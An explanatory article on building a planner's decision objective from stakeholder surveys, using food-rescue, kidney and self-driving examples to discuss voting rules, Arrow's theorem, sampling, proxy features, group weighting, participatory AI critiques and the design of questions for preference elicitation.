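# Turning stakeholder preferences into a planner's objective with surveys and voting rules

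## The task and the ideas it needs

Turning stakeholder preferences into a planner's objective means building a decision rule from people's survey answers. Statistical models predict what those people would say about new cases. When people disagree, a voting rule can combine their rankings into one ranking or one winner. Researchers have tried this for distributing donated food, prioritizing kidney patients and deciding what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash.

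A grocery store calls a charity with a load of food that will soon expire, and three pantries could take it. Pantry A is a five-minute drive away in a fairly well-off district, pantry B is fifteen minutes away in a much poorer one, and pantry C is even further. The volunteer drivers would send the food to A, while the pantry staff would send it to B. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, describes this conflict at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Donors there are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but favours wealthier neighbourhoods. Sending it where need is greatest makes the drives longer and drivers harder for the charity's staff to find.

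The planner is the person, committee or program that picks the pantry. The stakeholders are the people and groups that the decision affects or that help carry it out, which here means donors, pantries, volunteers and the charity's own staff. Each pantry is an alternative, meaning an option the planner can choose. The planner needs an objective, which is a rule or score for ranking the possible decisions. The stakeholders could instead vote on every load, but Kahng, Lee and colleagues point out in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that they would then have to find time to cast an informed vote on each new case. An objective has to work for loads and pantries that nobody has seen yet.

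For that reason it usually refers to features, the measured facts about an alternative, and never to pantries by name. A set of weights says how much each feature adds to or takes from an alternative's score. With features x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the usual form is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose there are only two features, driving time in minutes and the poverty rate of the district in per cent. A volunteer takes off 3 points per minute and adds 1 per percentage point of poverty. A pantry worker takes off 1 per minute and adds 2 per percentage point. With invented figures for the three pantries, the scores come out like this:

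| Pantry | Drive (minutes) | Poverty rate (%) | Volunteer's score | Pantry worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| B | 15 | 30 | −15 | 45 |
| C | 25 | 25 | −50 | 25 |

The scores in the volunteer's column rank A first, B second and C third. Multiplying both of her weights by ten would change the scores to −50, −150 and −500 but keep their order, so she would still give the same answer whenever someone asked her which of two pantries is better. Most surveys in this field consist of such questions, called pairwise comparisons. To treat her scores as strengths of preference, the planner would have to assume that the gap of 35 between B and C matters to her three and a half times as much as the gap of 10 between A and B. To add her scores to the pantry worker's, it would also have to assume that a point means the same to both of them.

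The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such sums made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he saw no way to say how much stronger one person's preference must be to offset another person's opposite preference, so he used only rankings. How often people choose an option doesn't measure its value either. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, all else being equal. It doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

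### Five voters and a disputed winner

Now let three volunteers and two pantry workers vote. The volunteers rank A over B over C, and the pantry workers rank B over C over A. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, and adds the points up over all voters. With three pantries, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place nothing:

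- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins by a point, even though three in five voters rank A first. In one-on-one majority votes, A beats both B and C by three to two. An alternative that beats each of the others this way is called the Condorcet winner.

Both choices can be defended. Nobody ranks B last, while two out of five voters rank A last. But if the planner sends the food to B, a majority can fairly complain that they all wanted it sent to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this debate to the two eighteenth-century founders of voting theory, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, after whom the two ideas are named.

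Other rules can elect still other winners from the same rankings. *Voting Rules*, the notes to a Harvard lecture by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives an example with 100 voters and five alternatives. Counting only first places elects an alternative that 64 of the voters rank last. The Borda count elects a second alternative, the Condorcet winner is a third, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places, elects a fourth.

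Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule has some problem of this kind. He showed that no procedure for combining individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The procedure must accept any individual rankings and always return a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle. It must rank x above y whenever everybody does, and no single person's preferences may prevail in every case. Finally, how it ranks x against y must depend only on how people rank x against y, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The Borda count violates this last condition. Suppose the two pantry workers reconsider C and now rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about A against B, but A now scores 8 to B's 7 and gets the food. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but can produce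 a cycle. If three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing a voting rule therefore means choosing which flaw to accept, and Kahng and colleagues conclude that the right choice often depends on the context.

Arrow's proof is about one fixed set of people and alternatives, whereas a food charity faces a new donation each time. This difference probably does not avoid the problem Arrow identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if there is no good method for voting even once, there is presumably none for voting repeatedly with different candidates.

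It does list ways of weakening the conditions. One is to assume that people's preferences share some structure. If everybody judges the options along a single scale and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a ranking. The five voters above happen to fit this pattern when the pantries are ordered by distance, but it would be optimistic to expect this when the options differ on half a dozen features. Another way is to use grades or scores, which contain more information than rankings, but this again raises the question of whether one person's points are comparable with another's.

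### Three routes from answers to an objective

The method draws on older ideas from voting theory and participatory design. Borda and Condorcet published on voting in the 1780s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field took off in the twentieth century with Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. The idea of having users design the systems they live under comes from participatory design, which Kahng dates to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it aimed to involve workers in planning their own jobs. Noothigattu and colleagues combined voting with machine learning in work presented at a conference in 2018, and Kahng, Lee and colleagues developed the approach in a 2019 paper under the name "virtual democracy".

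A planner can use survey answers in three ways. It can model each person and have the models vote on every decision, combine the individual models into one fixed set of weights, or fit a single model to everyone's answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) orders these methods by how much information about individuals they use. Fitting a single model uses the least. Combining the individual models uses the most, because it uses each person's weights, while voting uses only the rankings those weights produce.

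**A vote on every decision.** In this approach, called virtual democracy, the planner collects pairwise comparisons from each voter (about 100 each in the food project) and fits a separate model to each person's answers. When a load arrives, each model predicts how its voter would rank the pantries, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. In the example above, the planner would store five models and, using the Borda count, would send the food to B.

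This approach keeps a record of disagreement at every decision. The planner can report how volunteers or pantry staff ranked the winning pantry, and can switch voting rules without asking people new questions. But the approach ignores strength of preference, because a pantry that a voter's model puts narrowly ahead earns the same points as one that is far ahead. It also produces no single set of weights that anyone could inspect before the next case. Prediction errors become wrong votes, and the models in the food project got about one comparison in ten wrong. The planner also has to run every voter's model. Kahng and colleagues could do this because they had few voters and no great hurry, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues had 1.3 million voters and a car that had to decide in a split second.

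Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each person, then averaged everyone's weights and kept only the mean. Under their model of choice, almost any reasonable voting rule will select the alternative that scores highest on the averaged weights, so it no longer matters whether the rule is Borda or Condorcet. The planner gets a fast rule that treats the same features the same way every time and that anyone can inspect.

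On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model's choice matched the Borda winner over the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with using the individual models, but the test doesn't compare either with what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those cases, which is unknown.

Averaging also brings back the problem of scale. In the pantry example, the mean of the five voters' weights is −2.2 per minute and +1.4 per point of poverty, so B wins with a score of 9, against 3 for A and −20 for C. Multiplying the volunteers' weights by ten leaves each volunteer's own ranking unchanged, but the means become −18.4 and +6.8, and the food goes to A, which scores −24 against B's −72. Baharav and colleagues scale every person's set of weights to the same length before combining them. This stops differences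 in scale from affecting the result, but it requires the planner to treat everyone's preferences as equally strong.

A minority can fare badly under the average even so. If 60 per cent of voters have weights w and 40 per cent have exactly the opposite, −w, the average is 0.6w − 0.4w = 0.2w. That ranks everything just as the majority would, and the minority loses every comparison in every decision for as long as the rule is in use. Real groups are seldom perfect opposites. (A Borda count over the same two groups would side with the majority just as reliably, so voting afresh each time is no cure by itself.)

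The remaining option is to fit **one pooled model** to everyone's answers, as if a single, somewhat inconsistent person had given them all. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a kidney-exchange project by Freedman and colleagues that took this approach. In that project, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers learned one weight for each type without holding a vote. According to Baharav and colleagues, the classic method for training language models on human ratings pools its data in the same way.

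Of the three approaches, pooling takes the least of each person's time. An individual model needs dozens of answers from the same person, while a pooled model can use a handful from each of many people. But the planner no longer knows who disagreed with whom. Three of the five voters chose A over B and two chose B, so the pooled data show that people choose A 60 per cent of the time. Five people who were all unsure, but each leaned slightly towards A, could produce the same figure. A planner might reasonably treat those two groups differently, but the pooled figure doesn't distinguish them. A plain pooled fit also gives every answer equal weight, so someone who answered a hundred questions influences the result more than someone who stopped after ten, unless the planner corrects for it.

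## Deciding who is asked, what may count and how votes are weighted

Correcting for the fact that some people answered more questions than others requires a decision about how much each person should count. Baum (2020) argues that designers cannot avoid such decisions because society has no single ethical view. Anyone who wants a system to follow society's views must decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. In the food example, changing these decisions can change which pantry receives a load, even if nobody's preferences change.

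### Who takes part

The people affected by a decision have a claim to a say because they live with the result. They also know things that the planner's records omit, such as which pantry has a broken freezer. But they have their own interests, and each pantry gains from a rule that favours pantries like itself. Experts can predict what a rule would do, such as how many drivers would quit if the drives got longer, but they don't necessarily know better than anyone else how much a long drive should matter relative to poverty.

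The general public has a claim to be asked when the planner spends public money or uses public powers, though it may know little about the matter. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) found that people were concerned about the lack of public involvement in government algorithms, but that local awareness of the algorithms was very low more than six years after Pittsburgh and the surrounding county began building them into services. A planner who surveys the public would therefore have to explain the decision first.

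Some projects ask stand-ins instead of the affected people or the public. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers that reported participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. In one project, on a health-counselling program, actors played patients, and in another, educators played children. Stand-ins save time, but the planner learns what one group believes about another and may be unable to check whether those beliefs are right.

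Once the planner has settled which population to ask, it still has to find participants. An open call for volunteers is cheap, but it attracts people who care more or have more time. Suppose that half of the people affected want short drives to come first and half want poor districts to come first. If 30 per cent of the first half respond and only 10 per cent of the second, then 1,000 people produce 150 answers on one side and 50 on the other. The survey shows 75 per cent support for short drives, when the true figure is 50. Inviting a million people would still give 75 per cent. (The 1.3 million voters in Noothigattu and colleagues' car project had come to a website by choice, so their number is no protection against this kind of error.)

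In a quota sample, the organiser recruits a fixed number of people from each category so that, for instance, renters and pensioners each make up the same share of the sample as of the city. Within each category, however, the organiser still takes whoever is easiest to reach. If supporters of short drives are keener to respond at every age, an age quota does not correct the false 75 per cent.

Drawing people by lot gives everyone a known chance of an invitation, whether or not they know the organiser. It also allows chance error to be calculated. In a random sample of 100 people who split about evenly, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. But people can decline, and if keen people accept more often, they are again over-represented. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the final panel matches the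 population on traits such as age and education, but the panel still includes only people who are willing to attend.

A lottery can also miss a small group altogether. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random panel of 40 has about a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of its members. When such a group bears most of the consequences, the planner should draw some participants from it separately.

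There are several ways to look for a skewed sample:

- The planner can compare the participants with a census or with the charity's own records.
- It can compare early replies with those that came only after several reminders, since reluctant participants probably have more in common with people who never reply.
- It can choose a few non-respondents at random and make a serious effort to reach them.

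If a group is half of the population but only a fifth of the sample, multiplying its answers by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and everyone else's by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 restores the right shares. The correction assumes that the members who answered think like the members who didn't, which is often doubtful.

All of these checks require a record of who was invited and who refused. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, looked for such records in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. Researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly through organisations such as nonprofits and advocacy groups, and tended to recruit people who would use the system or produce its data. Some projects did not document how they found participants, and published papers seldom mentioned failed recruitment. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One warned that staying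 "too close to home" meant talking to the same people with the same interests, but the alternative was often cold calls. Another described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without securing a collaboration.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they found their interviewees among researchers they already knew, so the five accounts illustrate how recruitment happens but not how often it happens that way. Kim and colleagues also recommend recording refusals, because a refusal may come from mistrust of the university or charity that is asking. A planner that treats every non-reply as indifference would miss that mistrust.

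### Which features may count

Participants can only weigh the facts that the questionnaire contains. If it leaves out whether a pantry has a freezer, the model can't account for freezers, however much people care about them. If it includes the ethnic makeup of the district, the model will learn a weight for that, and the fitting process can't distinguish a weight based on need from one based on prejudice. The planner should therefore ask participants which facts are legitimate to consider before asking them to compare alternatives.

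Asking an open question before showing participants a list of features also guards against suggestion. A researcher on a resource-allocation project told Delgado and colleagues that many participants' priorities changed greatly during the process. Someone might start out wanting resources close to home, then see poverty rates in the comparisons and wonder whether these should matter too. The change could come from reflection or from deference to whoever wrote the list. The open question at least gives the planner a baseline for the final answers.

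A feature can be legitimate for one purpose and objectionable for another. Few people would object to a charity sending food to poorer districts. But indicators of poverty also contribute to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County has used since August 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the child-welfare hotline. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents on this tool and on police surveillance technology in Detroit and Oakland. In earlier research, affected families had objected that such a tool treats poverty as a defect in the parents. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that discussed this objection as one the county had considered or rejected. The county's ethical review concluded that it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. But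 accuracy doesn't settle whether a government may hold poverty against a family, just as a feature isn't fair merely because it predicts people's votes.

A forbidden trait can still affect the objective after the planner deletes it, because other features can act as proxies for it. Suppose a voter takes 10 points off any pantry in an immigrant district and doesn't care about housing. The planner deletes the immigration column before fitting the model but keeps the share of households that rent, which is 60 per cent in every immigrant district and 20 per cent everywhere else. A weight of −0.25 per percentage point of renting then reproduces the voter's rankings exactly, because the 40-point gap in renting makes pantries in immigrant districts score 10 points lower than elsewhere, all else equal. Real correlations are looser and would restore only part of the penalty, though several weak proxies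 together can restore more than any one alone.

One remedy is to keep the forbidden trait in the model during fitting, so that renting doesn't absorb its effect, and then set the trait's weight to zero when ranking pantries. This requires comparisons in which renting and immigration vary separately. It also requires showing participants the trait that the planner wants them to disregard, which some planners will find hard to defend.

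Another check is to compare results across groups after the model is built. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis of the Allegheny tool which found that the algorithm alone produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in how often calls were selected for investigation. Staff using their own judgement reduced this to 9 per cent. A disparity is a reason to look for proxies, but it doesn't prove there is one. Driving time in Pittsburgh also favours wealthier districts, yet a long drive takes a volunteer the same time whoever lives at the other end. A useful test is whether anyone would still want the feature if it had no correlation with the forbidden trait, which is true of driving time but not of the renting figure.

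Sometimes a majority openly wants a discriminatory feature. Asking the same majority whether to allow it would only confirm the result, so someone else has to make part of the decision. Anti-discrimination law settles some cases. In others, an ethics board or the group that would be disadvantaged could hold a veto. The planner should publish the limits, with reasons, before seeing any votes, because if it could invent a veto afterwards, it could throw out any result it disliked. Whoever writes the list of forbidden features still gains power over the outcome, and could exclude the poverty rate to keep wealthy donors happy. In kidney allocation, the list would help determine which patients get an organ.

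A dispute in Detroit shows why a claim of discrimination shouldn't be counted as one more preference. In September 2020 the city council heard public comments on a police facial recognition contract. The activist Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council approved the contract. According to Pandey and Saxena, the deliberation turned a claim about racial injustice into a preference that other preferences could outweigh. Tate may well be right about what victims want, but the number of people who want the technology has no bearing on whether it is biased.

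### How much each group counts

Suppose the planner has recruited 18 people and must choose between pantries A and B. All 12 volunteers prefer A, while all 4 recipients and both staff members prefer B. If each person gets one vote, A wins 12 to 6. If each group instead gets a third of the vote, B wins with two thirds. The table adds two other weightings, with invented figures for stake and knowledge.

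| Weighting | Volunteers (for A) | Recipients (for B) | Staff (for B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal heads | 67% | 22% | 11% | A |
| Equal groups | 33% | 33% | 33% | B |
| By stake | 30% | 50% | 20% | B |
| By knowledge | 44% | 31% | 25% | B |

If every person's vote counts equally, nobody has to explain why one person counts for more than another, and the organiser can't change the result by redrawing the boundaries between groups. But the result then depends on who is asked. There may be 12 volunteers only because volunteers were easiest to reach. And if each recipient runs a pantry that feeds 200 households, a count of everyone affected would include 800 households, who could easily outvote the drivers.

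When groups have equal weight, turnout no longer matters in this way, so recruiting another 12 volunteers with the same view would leave the result unchanged. Equal weighting suits a service in which each group does something the others can't do without, as food rescue needs both drivers and pantries. It also gives each staff member a sixth of the total vote and each volunteer a thirty-sixth, so one staff member counts as much as six volunteers. The outcome also depends on how the organiser defines the groups. Merging recipients and staff into one group produces a tie. Splitting the volunteers into drivers, food sorters and telephone callers gives them three of the five groups, and A wins.

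Weighting by stake favours the people with most to lose. A driver loses ten minutes, whereas a family may go without dinner. Stakes are hard to measure in a common unit, the same problem Arrow raised about adding up preferences, and people who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate. Volunteer drivers might reply that they can quit if the drives are too long. The planner has to take that seriously because no food arrives without drivers, but this concerns what is feasible and gives drivers no greater moral claim.

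Knowledge matters most when people disagree about a fact, such as which pantry can hand out the food before it spoils. If both answers are equally likely at the outset and people judge independently, the weighting most likely to reach the correct answer gives a person who is right with probability p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). If volunteers are right 60 per cent of the time, recipients 70 per cent and staff 80 per cent, their weights are about 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The volunteers' total is then 4.9 and B's is 6.2, which gives the shares in the table. Two staff members who share an office probably share their mistakes too, in which case the formula gives them too much weight. The formula also doesn't apply to how many minutes of driving are worth a percentage point of poverty, since nobody has a record of being right about that.

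Voting on the weights doesn't settle them, because that vote needs weights too. If each person gets one vote, the 12 volunteers could choose to weight everyone equally. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked participants at 412 Food Rescue how much each group should count. A planner can at least calculate the result under several weightings before arguing about them. In the example, A wins whenever the volunteers have more than half of the total weight, so any two weightings that both give them more than half, or both give them less, lead to the same pantry.

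### Who controls the agenda

Critics of participatory projects point out that the organiser usually makes all of these choices. People may express preferences between A and B, but someone else has decided that these are the options, which facts describe them and whether a vote is the right method.

In 74 of the 80 AI projects reviewed by Delgado and colleagues, the project leads chose the participants. Eight projects involved participants to shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them comment on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. Of the 68 projects that asked people for preferences or values, 57 did so only once. No project let participants reject AI as the solution, partly because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems and so would probably have missed any project that dropped AI because participants objected.

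Delgado and colleagues are especially critical of the models used in virtual democracy, which they call "algorithmic proxies". Participants supply data at one moment, and the model's predictions still count as their votes after their views have changed. Modelling votes is justified because people don't have time to vote on every load, but that doesn't explain why they should have no say over the features or the voting rule, which are chosen only occasionally.

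A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. It catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found participation in defining the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72. But it included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so it can't show how common influence is. Participation was rare in model development, the stage that matters most for an objective. Mushkani recorded it in 9 of the 131 projects, close to the 8 in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found for decisions about models and features, even though the two reviews selected projects differently. Planners seem much readier to discuss a system's purpose and supervision than the weights inside it.

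The way institutions record participation may help explain this. Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", arguing that agencies favour input that fits their paperwork, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and lose input that challenges the project itself. For example, an Allegheny County document reported six project-specific meetings as evidence of community engagement, but that passage didn't record what anyone had said. The process evaluation named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as participants, and no document included affected families. Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't establish how common the pattern is, and documents don't capture everything that happens in a meeting. Still, the argument applies with some force to pairwise comparisons, which can record "B is better than A" but not "neither" or "don't automate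 this" unless the planner adds a place for such answers.

The timing of participation also matters. *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after the objectives and data are fixed. Detroit police signed their facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval, three years before the hearing at which Petty spoke. In *Gear Shift*, Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue for involving communities before a government buys a system, because defining the problem already has lasting consequences.

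One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and added that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that it always is, because a token exercise can exploit people's time or replace a more serious one. Data & Society (2023) says that participation done well can avert harm, improve a programme or lead to its rejection. Some evidence also suggests that partners can benefit even when the technology falls out of use. Three of the five researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them, but some partners had gained funding, better data collection or more standing with governments. Participation is also possible on a large scale. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more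 than 30 African languages, though building a shared tool involves less conflict than dividing up scarce food.

Delgado and colleagues suggest that organisers specify how much authority participants have over each part of a project, rather than ask whether the project is participatory. For a food charity, this would mean saying in advance whether participants can add a feature, change the group weights or refuse the whole scheme. Such a promise is more credible if the organiser can't withdraw it. In Oakland, a city ordinance requires the council to consider a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology, and to find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe. Pandey and Saxena regard this as a partial escape from the trap. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that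 the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give it documents it had requested.

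## Designing the questions

The planner learns only what participants can express in their answers. A volunteer could rank all the pantries, choose between two of them, give each one a star rating, or state how many minutes of driving a point of poverty is worth. These formats take different amounts of her time and give the planner different information.

### What each format yields and costs

| Format | What the participant does | What the planner learns | Main drawback |
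|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Puts all the alternatives in order | Every pairwise comparison among them | Tiring with a long list |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | One comparison per question | Needs many questions and hides strength of preference |
| Rating | Gives each alternative one to five stars | A score for each alternative | People use the scale differently |
| Stated weights | Says how much each feature matters | The weights themselves | People may not know their own weights |
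| Budget allocation | Picks a set of options within a limit | What people would give up to get something else | Every option needs a cost estimate |

A ranking of m alternatives contains m(m − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so someone who ranks ten pantries has made 45 comparisons. Few people could sensibly rank a hundred alternatives, but they can rank a few at a time. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, timed people ranking small sets of proposals during a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, which covers vehicles such as snowmobiles. In 2013, 308 people used a website to rate, compare and rank proposals on 41 topics. On the trend line through the timings, comparing a pair took about 17 seconds and ranking six proposals took about 61. A ranking of six contains 15 comparisons, which would take over four minutes one at a time. Some of the 15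 follow from others, since anyone who puts A over B and B over C has also put A over C. Even allowing for this overlap, ranking six proposals took 63 per cent less time per unit of information than comparing a pair.

The star ratings from the same project were less reassuring. In an earlier and shorter paper with the same title, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) reported that after giving one idea a single star, people gave the next idea one star 41 per cent of the time and five stars 16 per cent of the time. After giving five stars, they gave the next idea one star 22 per cent of the time and five stars 39 per cent. The paper concluded that each rating influenced the next, but the pattern could also arise because some people are harsh or generous with every idea. Either way, ratings bring back the problem of comparing one person's points with another's.

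Pairwise comparisons don't need a rating scale. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which people were more accurate when comparing two items than when ranking all of them or giving precise numbers.

Asking for the weights directly is quick and gives the planner something it can publish. The difficulty is that "poverty matters twice as much as driving" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. If the planner measures driving in minutes, it might take off 1 point per minute and add 2 per percentage point of poverty. If it measures driving in hours, the same statement would take off 1 point per hour, and distance would hardly count. A better question is how much extra poverty would justify ten more minutes on the road. (Participants at 412 Food Rescue wrote rules of their own to set against models of their answers, while the analytic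 hierarchy process, which has been applied to kidney priorities, derives weights from comparisons between features.)

Budget allocation suits decisions in which several options can go ahead together. Suppose the food charity has $10,000 and is considering a freezer for pantry B for $6,000, a second van for $8,000 and a campaign to recruit drivers for $4,000. A volunteer who likes the van best may still choose the freezer and the campaign, because she values the two together more than the van alone. A ranking of the three items would not have revealed this. Researchers in the Netherlands developed a version of this format for public policy, called participatory value evaluation. Participants see the predicted effects of each project and choose a set that fits the government's budget. Researchers then fit a model to the chosen sets to estimate how much people value each effect. But the answers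 depend on the budget limit and the cost estimates. With $12,000, the same volunteer could have chosen the van and the campaign. The format would also be of little use for deciding which pantry should get a single load of food.

### How many comparisons are enough

If the planner only wants a collective ranking of a fixed list, nobody has to answer many questions. Lee, Goel and colleagues approximate the Borda count by repeatedly asking a random participant which of two random ideas is better and giving the preferred idea a point. After enough repetitions, the organiser ranks the ideas by their points.

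This works because an idea's Borda score equals the number of comparisons it would win if every participant compared it with every other idea. The five voters in the pantry example could make 15 comparisons, of which A would win 6, B 7 and C 2. Random questions estimate these shares (40, 47 and 13 per cent) the way an opinion poll estimates support for a party.

For an error of ε, every idea's estimated share must lie within 2ε/m of its true share. With three pantries and an error of 0.05, each share can be off by 3.3 percentage points, which is just enough for A and B to tie. The planner would know that C is last but could not be certain that B is ahead of A. With 100 ideas, the average share is 1 per cent, and the same error allows each share to be off by a tenth of a percentage point.

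Lee and colleagues measured how many answers this takes in practice by drawing the Finnish answers in random order until the average error fell to 0.05. The number rose almost linearly with the number of ideas, to about 191m − 517 comparisons for m ideas. Extrapolated to 100 ideas, this formula gives roughly 18,600 comparisons, or 19 for each of 1,000 participants. Accepting an error of 0.1 would lower that to 8 each, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 each.

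The figure of 19 is a long extrapolation, since no Finnish topic had more than 15 ideas. In theory, the total could grow in proportion to m log m, slightly faster than a straight line. If it did so from 15 ideas onwards, the figure would be about 27, which is still modest. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for every possible set of preferences is much weaker. They prove that (2m/ε²) ln(2m/δ) comparisons are enough to keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ. For a 5 per cent chance, that is about 664 comparisons from each of the 1,000 participants. The low figure therefore relies on other groups' preferences being about as easy to rank as the Finns'.

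The total number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of participants, so 100 people would have to answer about 186 questions each. Participants also have to trust the organiser to choose the pairs at random. The answers alone can't prove that the right idea won, and Lee and colleagues note that an organiser who had to prove this would need far more answers. A similar procedure finds an approximate Condorcet winner, but halving the error then multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16, compared with 4 for the Borda count. A Condorcet winner does usually exist. According to Lee and colleagues' shorter paper, 38 of the 41 Finnish topics had one.

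Even nineteen answers from a participant give very little information about how she would judge a pantry that wasn't on the list, so virtual democracy needs many more questions per voter.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next pair

Choosing pairs at random wastes some questions. If one pantry is nearer and in a poorer district, almost everyone will choose it, so the planner learns very little. In adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, a program uses the answers so far to choose the next pair.

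Suppose the planner wants to know how many percentage points of poverty make up for one extra minute of driving, and assumes the figure is between 0 and 10. The program offers a volunteer a choice between a nearby pantry and one that is four minutes further away in a district 20 points poorer. She chooses the further one, so her figure must be below 5. When the gap in poverty is only 10 points, she chooses the nearer one, so her figure must be above 2.5. When the gap is 15 points, she chooses the further one, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 3.75 and is consistent with her true figure of 3.

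Suppose that she misreads the first pair and chooses the nearer pantry. The program then treats her figure as above 5, and its next questions use gaps of 30 and then 25 points. However carefully she answers them, the estimate falls towards 5 and never reaches 3. Practical methods allow for mistakes, but early answers still determine which questions come later.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared adaptive questioning with random questioning on simulated people. Each person had random weights on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. One adaptive method asked about the pair whose options scored closest under its current model. A Bayesian method kept track of many models that fitted the answers and looked for a pair on which their predictions differed. When people's weights stayed fixed,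 both methods predicted new answers better than random questioning did.

The advantage could disappear when people changed their minds. When simulated people used ten features for their first 20 or 30 answers and then only the most important one, both methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered within 20 answers on average, even after a complete change of weights. Adaptive questions also helped little when people followed if-then rules that the program couldn't represent, or relied on several facts missing from the survey. Random errors in individual answers did less damage, and the Bayesian method still beat random questions. Simulations can't show how often real people behave in these ways, but the results are a reason to include some random pairs as a check.

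A program can also adapt its questions to the group and stop once only one alternative can still win. Naamani-Dery and colleagues report that earlier algorithms of this kind cut the information needed by more than half. But if interim results leak, people have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone whose favourite can no longer win may rank a tolerable rival above it to block a worse one. In tests on four real datasets, Naamani-Dery and colleagues found that opportunities to misreport in this way were rare and had little effect on the result. A program that avoided risky questions reduced these opportunities further, but needed more questions.

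Their system can detect when voters contradict their earlier answers, and the simplest remedy they mention is to disqualify the voter or even cancel the election. That would be harsh if honest people often contradict themselves.

### How often people change their answers

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, at least on hard questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

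Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched her most common answer, so the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. In the second study, the three easy pairs, on which nearly everybody agreed, scored between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent. The three controversial pairs scored between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent, so people went against their own usual answer about one time in seven. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. This inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict people's answers. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 86 per cent of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14 per cent of the time.

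People were more likely to waver between two patients whose scores were close under the person's own fitted weights. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. Adaptive questioning seeks out close pairs because they are the most informative, but these are also the pairs that people answer least reliably.

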